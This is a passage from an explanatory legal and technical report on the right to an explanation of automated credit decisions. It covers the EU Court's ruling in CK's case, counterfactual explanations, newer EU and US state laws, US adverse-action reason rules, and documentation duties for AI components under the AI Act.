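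The organisation must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient on its own, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system does not release an organisation from this duty. The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

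This weakens the case for using the expert's list as a model for explanations, though some of the list is still relevant. The Court objected to a bare formula and to exhaustive detail, but an intelligible explanation could well include the value CK received for each factor. Richard de la Tour thought an explanation should describe the criteria and their weighting, and that an organisation could voluntarily add the algorithm if doing so also helped the person understand the process.

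The judgment is less clear on whether people must be able to check an explanation. Richard de la Tour had proposed that the information be complete enough for CK to verify its accuracy and to confirm an "objectively verifiable" link between the method and the result. The Court's formal answer does not repeat this test. Instead, the Court said that CK is separately entitled to a copy of her personal data, so she can see whether they are correct, and to the profile that the company actually sent to the operator. If that profile differs from the one she received, the company must explain the difference.

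Access to data may help the loan applicant more than an explanation would. The Court noted that information duties also cover personal data that an organisation generates itself, and Richard de la Tour cited earlier rulings that people may need context to understand such data. The label "loan repayment" on a transfer to her sister is plausibly data of this kind. If so, she could ask for the labelled list of her transactions and find the error, even if nobody could explain why the classifier had made it.

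### How authorities weigh trade secrets

Companies often reply to such requests that the information is a trade secret. Under a 2016 EU directive, information is a trade secret if people in the relevant trade do not generally know it, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Austrian law went further and generally denied people access to their data where access would compromise a business or trade secret.

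The Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion, because the interests must be balanced in each individual case and a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance. A company that considers information protected must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person will see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the data in the 25 comparison cases.

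The Court set some limits on the weighing but gave no formula for it. Any restriction must be necessary and proportionate. Where possible, the authority should inform the person in a way that does not reveal the secret, and the weighing cannot result in a refusal to provide any information. A court may order full or partial disclosure, to the extent that the person needs it for an effective legal remedy. The authority can demand whatever information it needs for its task, and its staff have a duty of professional secrecy.

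In the loan case, an authority would probably first consider what the applicant needs to contest the refusal. The labels on her own transactions and the points she received reveal almost nothing about how the classifier works, so secrecy would be a weak reason to withhold them. The lender has a better claim to protect the full points table, which a competitor could copy. The authority might therefore let her see her own results and check for itself that they match the table. Richard de la Tour similarly expected few real conflicts between secrecy and the right to an explanation, because people do not need the algorithm to understand a decision and the right therefore seldom requires disclosing trade secrets.

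The Vienna court pointed out a drawback of this procedure when it referred its questions. If only the authority sees the details, the person cannot check whether the explanation is true and has to rely on officials to look closely enough. Górski reviewed rulings from several countries and found that courts have generally required companies to disclose the categories of data, the main factors and the role of automation. They have not required source code, exact parameters or enough detail for a person to recalculate her own score.

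### Counterfactual explanations

Telling CK how different data would have changed the result, as the Court suggested, would be a counterfactual explanation, though the judgment does not use the term. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, had proposed such explanations as a way around the dispute over the GDPR. In one of their examples, someone earning £30,000 is refused a loan but would have received it with an income of £45,000. A counterfactual explanation gives the values of certain variables that led to a model's score, and the different values that would have led to another specified score if everything else had stayed the same.

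Such statements are meant to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without having to follow the model's internal logic. The authors wanted organisations to provide them for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, whether or not a human took part.

Many changes could reverse a refusal, and the most useful is usually a small one. To find it, the method keeps the trained model fixed and searches for altered inputs x′ by solving

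min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x stands for the person's actual inputs, f for the model and y′ for the desired result. The first term is large when the altered inputs, x′, fail to produce that result, and the second measures how far x′ is from the actual inputs. λ sets how much reaching the desired result matters. In practice, the program solves for x′, raises λ and repeats until the result is close enough to y′.

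The choice of distance d determines which explanation comes out. The authors suggested

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

which adds up the changes in all the inputs after dividing each by its median absolute deviation (MAD). To calculate the MAD of an input, one takes the median over many people, measures how far each person is from it and takes the median of those distances. A change therefore counts for less if people commonly differ that much on the input.

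In the loan example, the inputs are the three rows of the scorecard, where the applicant has 90, 40 and 30 points and needs a total of 200. If the MAD is 20 points for debt ratio and 10 for each of the others, raising debt ratio by 40 points has a distance of 40/20 = 2, while the same increase in payment history or length of credit history has a distance of 4. Splitting the increase equally between debt ratio and payment history gives 20/20 + 20/10 = 3. The closest counterfactual is therefore also the simplest: 40 more points for debt ratio would have reversed the refusal. An ordinary squared distance would instead favour adding about 13 points to every row, which is harder to explain and act on.

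A badly chosen distance measure can produce absurd counterfactuals. In the paper's test, a small neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Using an unweighted squared distance, and with race restricted to its two recorded values, the program proposed grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6. Later research has also found that counterfactuals can be unstable.

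The explanation also depends on which inputs the counterfactual is calculated from. If it uses the scorecard's inputs, the applicant learns that her debt ratio was 40 points short, and she might try to pay off a loan she doesn't have. If the method instead treats the whole chain, from bank transactions to decision, as one function, she might learn that the lender would have approved her application if the monthly transfer had not been in her account. That identifies the error, although the lender still wouldn't have explained why the classifier made it. A single counterfactual may also involve something the person cannot change, so the paper recommended offering several.

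Discrimination is harder to detect with counterfactual explanations. In the law school test, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the inputs the decision depends on. The paper reporting the test concludes that large-scale statistical analysis is probably a better tool for finding systematic bias than any explanation of single decisions. This is a problem for Selbst and Powles, who think an explanation should at least let a person judge whether she has a claim for discrimination. Vredenburgh partly addresses it by including population-level causal explanations in the right to explanation, with experts available free of charge to provide them. The applicant could then learn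 whether the classifier tends to mislabel transfers made by people who support relatives.

### Rights in newer EU laws

Three newer laws contain rights to an explanation that overlap with the GDPR but do not require the decision to be solely automated.

| Provision | Decisions covered | What the person can obtain | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied; usually also human intervention and a chance to contest | In application since May 2018 |
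| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on the output of a listed high-risk system, with significant effects that the person considers harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights | The role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | General date of application 2 August 2026 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | An explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision; a review | Applicable from 20 November 2026 |
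| Platform Work Directive | Decisions about platform workers that an automated system takes or supports | An explanation; written reasons for the most serious decisions; a review | Transposition due 2 December 2026 |

Article 86 of the AI Act comes closest to a duty to explain a component. The deployer must explain both the decision and the AI system's role in the procedure, so a lender could not describe its threshold and leave out the classifier. But the article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right. Górski concludes that in credit scoring the Consumer Credit Directive applies instead. Article 86 could still matter where that directive does not apply and a human plays a real part in the decision, because the GDPR right does not cover such decisions.

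The start date of Article 86 of the AI Act is open to argument. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement does not cover it, and it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part of Chapter III. A deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. An affected person could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list of uses in Annex III, and that this list is enough to identify the systems it covers.

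The Consumer Credit Directive is the easiest of these laws for the loan applicant to use. Its rights apply if the assessment "involves" automated processing, so she doesn't have to prove that the officer's signature was a formality. She can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation, give her own view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The directive's wording on logic and significance resembles the GDPR's, and Górski expects the GDPR to guide how the directive is interpreted.

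Górski also argues that a technical explanation is not enough for consumers and that lenders should have to add a legal justification for the decision. This would help an applicant who wants to know whether the lender was entitled to count her debts as it did. But lenders could give the justification in place of a faithful account of what the system did. The Court's phrase "actually applied" would rule out that substitution under the GDPR, and courts could read the same limit into the directive.

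The Platform Work Directive entitles people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders and drivers, to an explanation of a decision that an automated system took or supported. The platform must also give them a contact person to discuss it with. If the platform suspends or closes an account or refuses payment, it must provide written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. Workers can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. The platform must provide the written reasons even if the worker doesn't ask for them, whereas a person has to request an explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR, and CK also had to litigate.

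In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, in a package separate from the changes to the AI Act. They would reword Article 22 as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed, and clarify that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. Another amendment would let organisations refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. Much would depend on how courts defined abuse, since an applicant who is refused credit wants her data in order to challenge that decision. These are only proposals, so they do not change the wording that the Court interpreted in CK's case.

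## Stating the main reasons for a credit refusal

CK needed years of litigation to learn how an automated assessment had counted against her. Since the 1970s, lenders in the United States have had to give their main reasons for refusing credit, and an applicant does not have to prove that software made the decision.

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the federal law against discrimination in lending, in 1974 and added the duty to give reasons in 1976. The duty covers refusals and other "adverse actions", such as closing an account or worsening its terms. The lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and must either state its reasons or explain how to obtain them.

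Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give specific reasons, including the principal ones. It is not enough to say that the refusal followed the lender's internal policies or that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The lender in the invented example therefore could not simply write that the applicant scored 160 points and needed 200, even though this is true.

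### What counts as a reason

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the main federal regulator of consumer finance. *Comment for 1002.9*, the CFPB's official commentary on credit refusal notices, sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored. A lender cannot leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. For example, if the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason for the refusal, the notice must include it.

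The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It is enough to state "length of residence", without adding that she had lived at her address for too short a time. "Debt ratio" would probably be enough too, even if the applicant did not know which transactions had produced it.

The commentary also covers decisions made in stages. If a scoring system refuses the application, the reasons must come from the factors it scored. If the application passes the scoring stage and an employee then refuses it, the reasons must come from what the employee reviewed, even if the scoring system used the same facts. If the score falls into a grey band and an employee then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both stages.

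These rules identify the component that produced the refusal, which may not be the one that caused the error. In the loan example, the applicant failed at the scorecard, so the reasons must come from its three rows, not from the classifier that mislabelled the transfers to her sister.

### Key factors and principal reasons

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which regulates credit bureaus and the use of their reports, requires separate disclosures. A lender must tell the applicant if it relied even partly on information that came from neither her nor its own files. If it used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, in order of importance. It may list a fifth if one of them is the number of inquiries, meaning requests to see her credit report.

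The principal reasons for a refusal can differ from the key factors behind a credit score. Suppose the lender also bought a score from a credit bureau and added it to the scorecard as a fourth row. The bureau's key factors might be high card balances and a recent missed payment, while the lender refused the loan mainly because of a debt ratio that the bureau had never seen. The CFPB therefore states in its commentary that disclosing the key factors does not satisfy ECOA. It is also not enough for a lender to say that it used a credit report. If overdue debts on the report led to the refusal, the lender must say so in the notice.

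The applicant's rights also depend on how the lender obtained the data. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a borrower whose lender looks at her rental history before refusing her credit. If a credit bureau supplied the record, she can dispute it with the bureau. If she gave the lender direct access to her bank account, she may be able to complain only to the lender.

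### Two rankings of one score

A real scorecard may have a dozen rows or more, so the lender has to decide which ones were the principal reasons for the refusal. The choice depends on what the lender compares the applicant's points with. The first two columns below use the figures from the loan example. The third uses hypothetical averages for applicants who only just passed: 105 points for payment history, 68 for debt ratio and 30 for length of credit history, a total of 203.

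| | Points below the maximum | Points below the average applicant | Points below those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 30 | 15 |
| Debt ratio | 80 | 20 | 28 |
| Length of credit history | 70 | 5 | 0 |

Debt ratio ranks first and payment history last when the applicant's points are compared with the maximum. If they are compared with the average applicant's points instead, payment history ranks first and length of credit history hardly matters. Both rankings are accurate. The first shows where she had the most points left to gain, while the second shows where she was weaker than other people, which helps explain why she failed when the average applicant, with 215 points, would have passed.

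The maximum also depends more on the scorecard's design than on the applicant. An applicant with average points in every row would be 30, 60 and 65 points below the maximum, so length of credit history would come first on her list, even though hers was average and she got the loan.

The two lists would lead the applicant to do different things. If payment history came first, she would probably pay every bill on time and wait. That might not be enough, since raising her payment history to the average would bring her total only to 190. If debt ratio came first, she would try to reduce her debts, and recovering half of the 80 missing points would get her the loan. She might also notice that her debts were too small to explain the problem and ask how the lender had counted them. A letter that gave payment history as the only reason would not prompt her to ask.

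The CFPB's commentary allows a lender to compare the applicant with the average of all applicants or with the average of those at or slightly above the passing score. A lender may use another method if its results are substantially similar to those of either comparison. Comparison with the maximum may not qualify here, because it ranks length of credit history as the second most important reason even though the applicant was only 5 points below the average for all applicants and level with those who just passed. The two approved methods also rank the reasons differently here, so the lender can lawfully put either payment history or debt ratio first. The commentary does not require the lender to tell the applicant which comparison it used.

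### Complex models and the withdrawn circulars

A lender using a scorecard can see how each factor affected the score, but with a complex model it may not know which factors mattered most. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that the duty to give reasons is the same whatever technology a lender uses. ECOA therefore does not permit a lender to use an algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and not understanding its own method is no defence. In a footnote, the Bureau added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders relying on them must be able to check the approximation, which may not be possible for models that are hard to interpret.

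A second circular, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), dealt with the sample forms that accompany Regulation B, on which lenders can tick common reasons. It warned lenders using AI or complex models not to rely on this checklist if its reasons did not accurately and specifically describe their own. The Bureau added that if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would need to give details such as the type of shop. By the same reasoning, "debt ratio" might be too vague for a refusal that turned on one monthly transfer.

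The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It gave general reasons for withdrawing the whole group and did not identify an error in either circular. It said that it would issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance, that it was cutting back enforcement, and that companies had no strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. The Bureau described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but the law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, updated on 2 April 2026, still listed both as withdrawn.

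The duty remains because it has always rested on the Act and Regulation B. Circulars never imposed legal requirements on outside parties, according to the CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars*. The Bureau amended Regulation B in 2026, but the changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concern discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes, not refusal notices.

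The withdrawal of the 2022 circular removed the main regulator's statement that complexity is no excuse, but a court could still reach that conclusion from the rule that reasons must describe the factors "actually considered or scored". The Bureau may also have repeated the statement since. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a column in a mortgage trade magazine, reports that the Bureau issued Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026 with much the same message. No such circular appears in the CFPB's *Recent updates*, but that page lists mainly press releases and reports, so it might not include one. State attorneys general and other federal agencies can still enforce the Act, and applicants can sue.

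### The choices behind the list

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), by Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan, is the best-known criticism of this approach. It groups principal reasons and counterfactual explanations together as "feature-highlighting explanations" because both pick out a few inputs and withhold the rest. Selecting those inputs depends on judgments that the reader cannot see, although it looks like a technical step.

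One judgment is which of two unlike changes is easier to make, such as raising a payment history score by 20 points or cutting a debt by a fifth. Statistical measures such as the median absolute deviation (MAD) estimate this from how much people differ, but people may differ widely on something that few of them can change. For example, incomes vary a great deal, but someone who cannot find a better job may be unable to raise theirs.

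Another difficulty is relating a change in an input to something a person can do. One action may alter several inputs. If the applicant paid off an old credit card and closed it, her debt ratio might improve while her credit history became shorter, and the scorecard awards points for both. A change may also harm the applicant in ways the lender never considers. Stopping the transfers to her sister would raise her score, but her sister might depend on the money. The advice also holds only if the model is the same when she applies again. If the lender raised the threshold to 220 in the meantime, 40 extra points would no longer be enough.

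Barocas and colleagues find no easy remedy. To choose the reasons most useful to a particular applicant, the lender would have to learn more about her life and decide for her which changes were reasonable, although the explanation was meant to let her decide. The choice also gives the lender power, since it could favour reasons that steer applicants towards its own products, such as a loan to consolidate their debts. Disclosing more would reduce this power, but enough detailed explanations would eventually reveal the model that the lender wants to keep secret.

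The criticism is most damaging when a list serves as advice. ECOA does not require advice, and a lender may name a factor without suggesting any change. But an applicant is likely to read "debt ratio" as something to fix, and the ranking problem arises whether or not she does. A lender with a simple scorecard could partly answer the objection by printing the comparison next to the reason, for example "payment history: 90 points, average 120". That would show her what the list measures, though not which change is feasible for her.

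### Why a short list may still be worth having

Short lists are practical because people get them without a court case and can read them in a minute. Applicants can also check the reasons against their own lives without knowing anything about models. Someone who has never missed a payment will recognise "delinquent credit obligations" as a mistake. According to the 1976 Senate report on the amendments, which the CFPB quoted in its 2022 circular, one purpose of the duty was to let people correct a decision based on wrong or inadequate information, or take steps to improve their credit.

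A short list is also fairly easy to enforce. An official can check whether the notice arrived on time, whether it used a forbidden stock answer, and whether the system scored the factors the notice names. These checks do not require agreement on what it means to understand a neural network. It is harder to check that the lender gave every principal reason, because that requires the points and the averages, which are not in the notice.

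The duty to give reasons may change what lenders do before anyone applies. In *Treadway v. Gateway Chevrolet Oldsmobile* (2004), a federal appeals court reasoned that lenders who know they must explain their decisions will be discouraged from discriminating. This benefit doesn't depend on applicants reading their letters. It is probably weaker when a model finds its own patterns in data, since perhaps nobody chose the factor that disadvantages a group. The 2026 amendments weaken it further. Cooley reports that they removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, which could make a neutral practice unlawful because of its unequal effects.

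The advice to stop at four reasons is less well supported. The commentary cites no study for that number, and a fifth reason could be the one that contains the error. However, if the error is in the classifier, even a full list of scorecard factors would not reveal it.

### California and Colorado

Two states have adopted broader duties, and companies must comply with both sets from 1 January 2027. Unlike ECOA, these duties also cover decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care.

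California's rules are closer to the GDPR. Regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on that technology. A consumer can then ask about the technology's logic, and the answer must enable her to understand how it processed her personal information to produce an output about her and how the business used that output in its decision. These rules apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so they would not cover a credit refusal if a loan officer had reviewed the file properly, but would if the officer signed everything.

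The exemptions may matter more to a refused borrower than the right itself. The California Act does not apply to personal information covered by the federal financial privacy law, which includes most of what a lender collects about a loan applicant. The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) notes that Colorado's law applies to some data that California's rules exempt.

Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April, according to Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. The governor signed a narrower replacement on 14 May, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted in May that a pending lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay it.

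| | Federal credit notice | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Adverse credit decisions, automated or not | Significant decisions in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment | Adverse decisions in seven fields that technology materially influenced |
| How the person gets it | Notice within 30 days, with the reasons or the right to request them | On request | Notice within 30 days, with more on request |
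| Main content | Specific principal reasons | Logic, and how the business used the output | The decision and the role the technology played |
| Data | Names of the factors | How the technology processed her information | Types, categories and sources, with a way to request and correct the data |

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies where an automated output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, so it would cover the loan despite the officer's signature. After a refusal, the lender must describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language. On request, it must identify the system, its version and its developer, and the types and sources of data, as far as the developer has supplied this information. A firm that knowingly sells a component for use in such a system counts as a developer and must give the lender what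 it needs for these disclosures. This settles who has to help when the lender bought its classifier from someone else, which UNESCO left open.

The draft rules that the state's Department of Law published in August required notices to give the principal reasons for a decision, which the statute does not. According to the privacy law blog Byte Back (2026), the reasons would have to be specific, and a reference to "internal standards or policies" would not be enough. The wording is almost that of Regulation B, but it applies to the law's other fields as well as credit. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported on 2 December that the department had adopted its final rules, which include loan servicing and debt collection and specify when a company can decline a request for human review. Whether Colorado notices must contain principal reasons depends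 on the wording of those rules. For credit, a federal notice can also serve as the Colorado one, but only if it contains everything the state requires.

Colorado's amended AI law entitles customers who are refused credit to the types and sources of data used, and to instructions for requesting the data and correcting mistakes. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) summarises this as making banks show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them, but under the statute customers have to request the data. They can also ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable", by someone who has authority to change the decision and does not simply defer to the system. Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, so customers cannot sue over them as they could under ECOA.

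The applicant's success might then depend on whether the label falls under an exception to Colorado's right to correct data, which does not cover opinions, predictions, scores or protected evaluations. The lender could argue that "loan repayment" is the classifier's prediction about a transfer whose amount and date it recorded correctly. The applicant could answer that the statute lists classifications separately from predictions when it defines automated outputs, and that the exception does not include classifications. On her reading, the label is a false statement about her bank account, and the lender has to correct it.

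## The view that every component should be documented

A refusal letter that gives "debt ratio" as the main reason may satisfy US credit law, but it doesn't show which transactions went into the ratio or which version of the classifier labelled them. Supporters of component records want the lender to record such details for every part of its decision system, whether or not the applicant sees them. The records are intended for people who check these systems, such as auditors, regulators and the lender's own engineers.

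### Why a letter is not enough

In the loan example, the error arises in the classifier, before the scorecard runs, but errors could also arise at either end of the chain. The bank's data feed might deliver the same repayment twice, which would worsen the applicant's debt ratio before any model ran. Or the lender might lower its threshold from 210 points to 200 and forget to update the software in one office. That office would then keep refusing applicants with 205 points while the others approved them. Even a complete explanation of the scorecard would reveal neither fault.

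Components also change. Suppose the lender bought its classifier from a software firm, which retrains it in May. The same monthly transfer might count as family support in April and as a loan repayment in June, although the lender has changed nothing. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that different organisations often control different parts of a decision system. Companies often log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, configuration or thresholds that shaped the result. It can then be impossible to tell which configuration produced a contested decision.

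A letter to the applicant cannot fill this gap, because very different cases produce the same letter. An applicant with heavy debts and one with a generous attitude to her sister would both get a letter citing "debt ratio". An auditor would need to see the labels to tell the two cases apart, and could count the other people affected by the fault only if the lender had kept everyone's labels. Most of those people would never complain, because they would have no reason to suspect an error.

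Lenders also need component records to write honest letters to applicants. If the lender has not kept the labels, it cannot tell the applicant which transactions counted against her.

### Datasheets and model cards

The idea of documenting components separately came from engineering. Electronics manufacturers supply even simple parts with a datasheet that gives operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the same for the datasets used to train models, in *Datasheets for Datasets*. In their proposal, a dataset's creators answer questions about why they created it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled the data, which uses are unsuitable and who maintains it.

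The question about labelling would be the most useful for the loan. If the people who labelled the training transactions had no category for family support, they may have labelled regular transfers between relatives as loan repayments, and the classifier would then have learned the same mistake.

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards soon afterwards, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They wanted developers to report a model's intended uses, its training data, and its performance separately for different groups and conditions. Suppose the classifier labels 98% of all transactions correctly but only 80% of regular transfers between relatives, which make up 2% of transactions. Correcting all of those errors would raise the overall figure only to 98.4%. Anyone who looked only at the overall figure would miss a fault that can lead a lender to refuse some people a loan.

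Neither a model card nor a datasheet covers the whole chain, but together they can supply much of what the law now requires. The appliedAI Institute's *Technical Documentation*, a guide for companies, matches model cards to the AI Act's requirements on a system's purpose and versions, and datasheets to those on data.

### What the AI Act requires for high-risk systems

Credit scoring is one of the EU AI Act's high-risk uses. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) divides the explanation duties for such systems into three layers: technical documentation, instructions for deployers, and explanations for affected people under Article 86. The first two come closest to a duty to keep component records. A lender that assembles and uses its own scoring system is both provider and deployer, even if it bought the classifier.

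Under Article 11, the lender must prepare technical documentation before it puts the system into use, and must keep it up to date. The minimum contents are in *Annex IV*, which the European Commission publishes online. Four of them concern how the system works:

- the general logic of the system and its algorithms
- the key design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them
- the system's optimisation goal, and "the relevance of the different parameters"
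- how software components "build on or feed into each other"

For the loan, the general logic would be that the classifier labels transactions, the scorecard adds points and the rule compares the total with 200. The design choices would include the list of labels and the reasons for setting the threshold at 200.

The phrase about parameters is harder to apply because, in machine learning, a parameter is usually a number that the model learns in training, and nobody could state the relevance of each of the classifier's millions of parameters. A more sensible reading is that the lender should explain the importance of the main inputs and settings, such as the payee's name or the confidence level at which the classifier accepts a label. Measuring that importance in a complex model is a separate technical problem.

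The item on how components feed into each other is the closest the Act comes to UNESCO's idea that each building block contributes to the outcome. It also covers parts that would not count as AI by themselves. A manager could have written the 200-point rule by hand, but it is still a software component that receives the scorecard's output. But the Annex IV documentation describes the system in general. The lender could complete it before anyone applied for a loan, so it would not include how far the classifier moved a particular person's score.

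Information about individual cases has to come from logs. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks, notice substantial changes and monitor the system in use. It specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. A lender might argue that logging the time, score and result of each credit decision is enough. An authority could answer that people need the transaction labels in the log to identify the risk of mislabelling, but the article does not settle the matter.

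Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Six months could be too short for a dispute. CK's challenge to her credit assessment in Austria lasted for years, and a company that deleted its logs after six months could not have reconstructed the assessment for her.

Article 13 requires a provider to design the system so that deployers, the people who use it, can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, include information that helps to explain or interpret the output. In the loan example, the instructions could tell the officer to check any large transfer that the classifier labelled with low confidence. But the article refers to the system's output, so a provider might explain the final score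 without mentioning the debt ratio or the labels behind it.

Article 25(4) requires the lender and the software firm that supplied the classifier to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help that the lender needs to comply with the Act. The article doesn't list the information, so what the lender receives depends largely on how well it negotiates. The article exempts suppliers that make components, other than general-purpose models, publicly available under a free and open-source licence. A lender that downloaded a free classifier would have to test and document it without the developer's help.

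### A record for the transaction classifier

The table below shows a possible record for the classifier, with invented details. The third column lists the related information that Annex IV requires, and the fourth lists additions that would help an auditor but are not expressly required by the Act.

| Entry | Record | Required by the Act | Good practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | A software firm supplied it and trained it on 2 million transactions that its staff labelled | Use of third-party tools; origin of the data and labelling procedure | A contact at the supplier who can answer technical questions |
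| Input | Date, amount, payee and reference text of each transaction in the past 12 months | Specifications of input data, as appropriate | A copy of the inputs in each case |
| Output | One of 12 labels for each transaction, with a confidence figure; the repayments go into the debt ratio | Expected output and its quality | The labels and confidence figures in each case |
| Function | A neural network chooses the label from the payee, the text and the pattern of payments | General logic, key design choices, relevance of parameters | An explanation of doubtful labels, with a warning about its reliability |
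| Contribution | The debt ratio determines up to 120 of the scorecard's 370 points | How the classifier feeds the scorecard and the rule | How far a different label would have moved the score |
| Known errors | Correct for 98% of transactions, but for only 80% of regular transfers between relatives | Limitations, and accuracy for specific groups | An estimate of how many refusals the errors caused |
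| Version | 3.2, in use since 4 May; it replaced 3.1 | Versions of the system and relevant software; changes to the system | The classifier's version on the record of every decision |
| Responsible person | The head of credit data, who can suspend the classifier | The provider's name; signatures on test reports | A named person for each component |

The Act does not require this layout or a separate record for each component. Some entries in the last column may also be needed for other reasons. For example, the applicant's labels are probably personal data that she can ask to see under the GDPR.

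Suppose an auditor investigates the applicant's complaint. The decision log shows that version 3.2 of the classifier labelled the applicant's transfer to her sister as a loan repayment, with low confidence. The entry on known errors shows that the classifier is wrong about one in five such transfers. The auditor corrects the label, recalculates the score and finds that the lender should have approved the loan. She can then search for other applicants who sent money to relatives and were refused after 4 May.

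With only the third column, the auditor would know about the classifier's weakness but might not be able to tell whether it had affected this applicant. The design file and the case log are each much less useful without the other.

### General-purpose models as components

The classifier might be built on a general-purpose model, such as a large language model from OpenAI or Google, which would add another company to the chain. Article 53 requires the providers of these models to keep technical documentation for authorities and give information to downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own systems. The model providers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training.

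The documentation for authorities follows *Annex XI*, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". It covers the architecture, the number of parameters, the formats of inputs and outputs, the training data and the key design choices. The shorter Annex XII, on information for downstream providers, includes the architecture, formats, technical requirements for integration and information on training data, but not the reasons for design choices. The software firm would therefore receive less information about its most important component than a regulator could demand.

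Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, note that providers of free, open-source models without systemic risk need only the copyright policy and the training summary. Systemic risk is the Act's category for the most capable models. To qualify for the exemption, providers must, among other conditions, allow others to modify the model and publish information about its architecture and use.

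The Model Documentation Form combines the items from both annexes in one document. It is part of the transparency chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary and which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. For each item, the form indicates whether the information is meant for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. Companies that sign the chapter agree to complete the form and keep it up to date. Other companies must show in another way that they comply with Article 53. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

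These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August.

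Even complete answers would not explain why the model labelled a particular transfer as a debt, but they would help the software firm judge whether the model suited the task and decide what to test before selling the classifier.

### Dates, simplifications and standards

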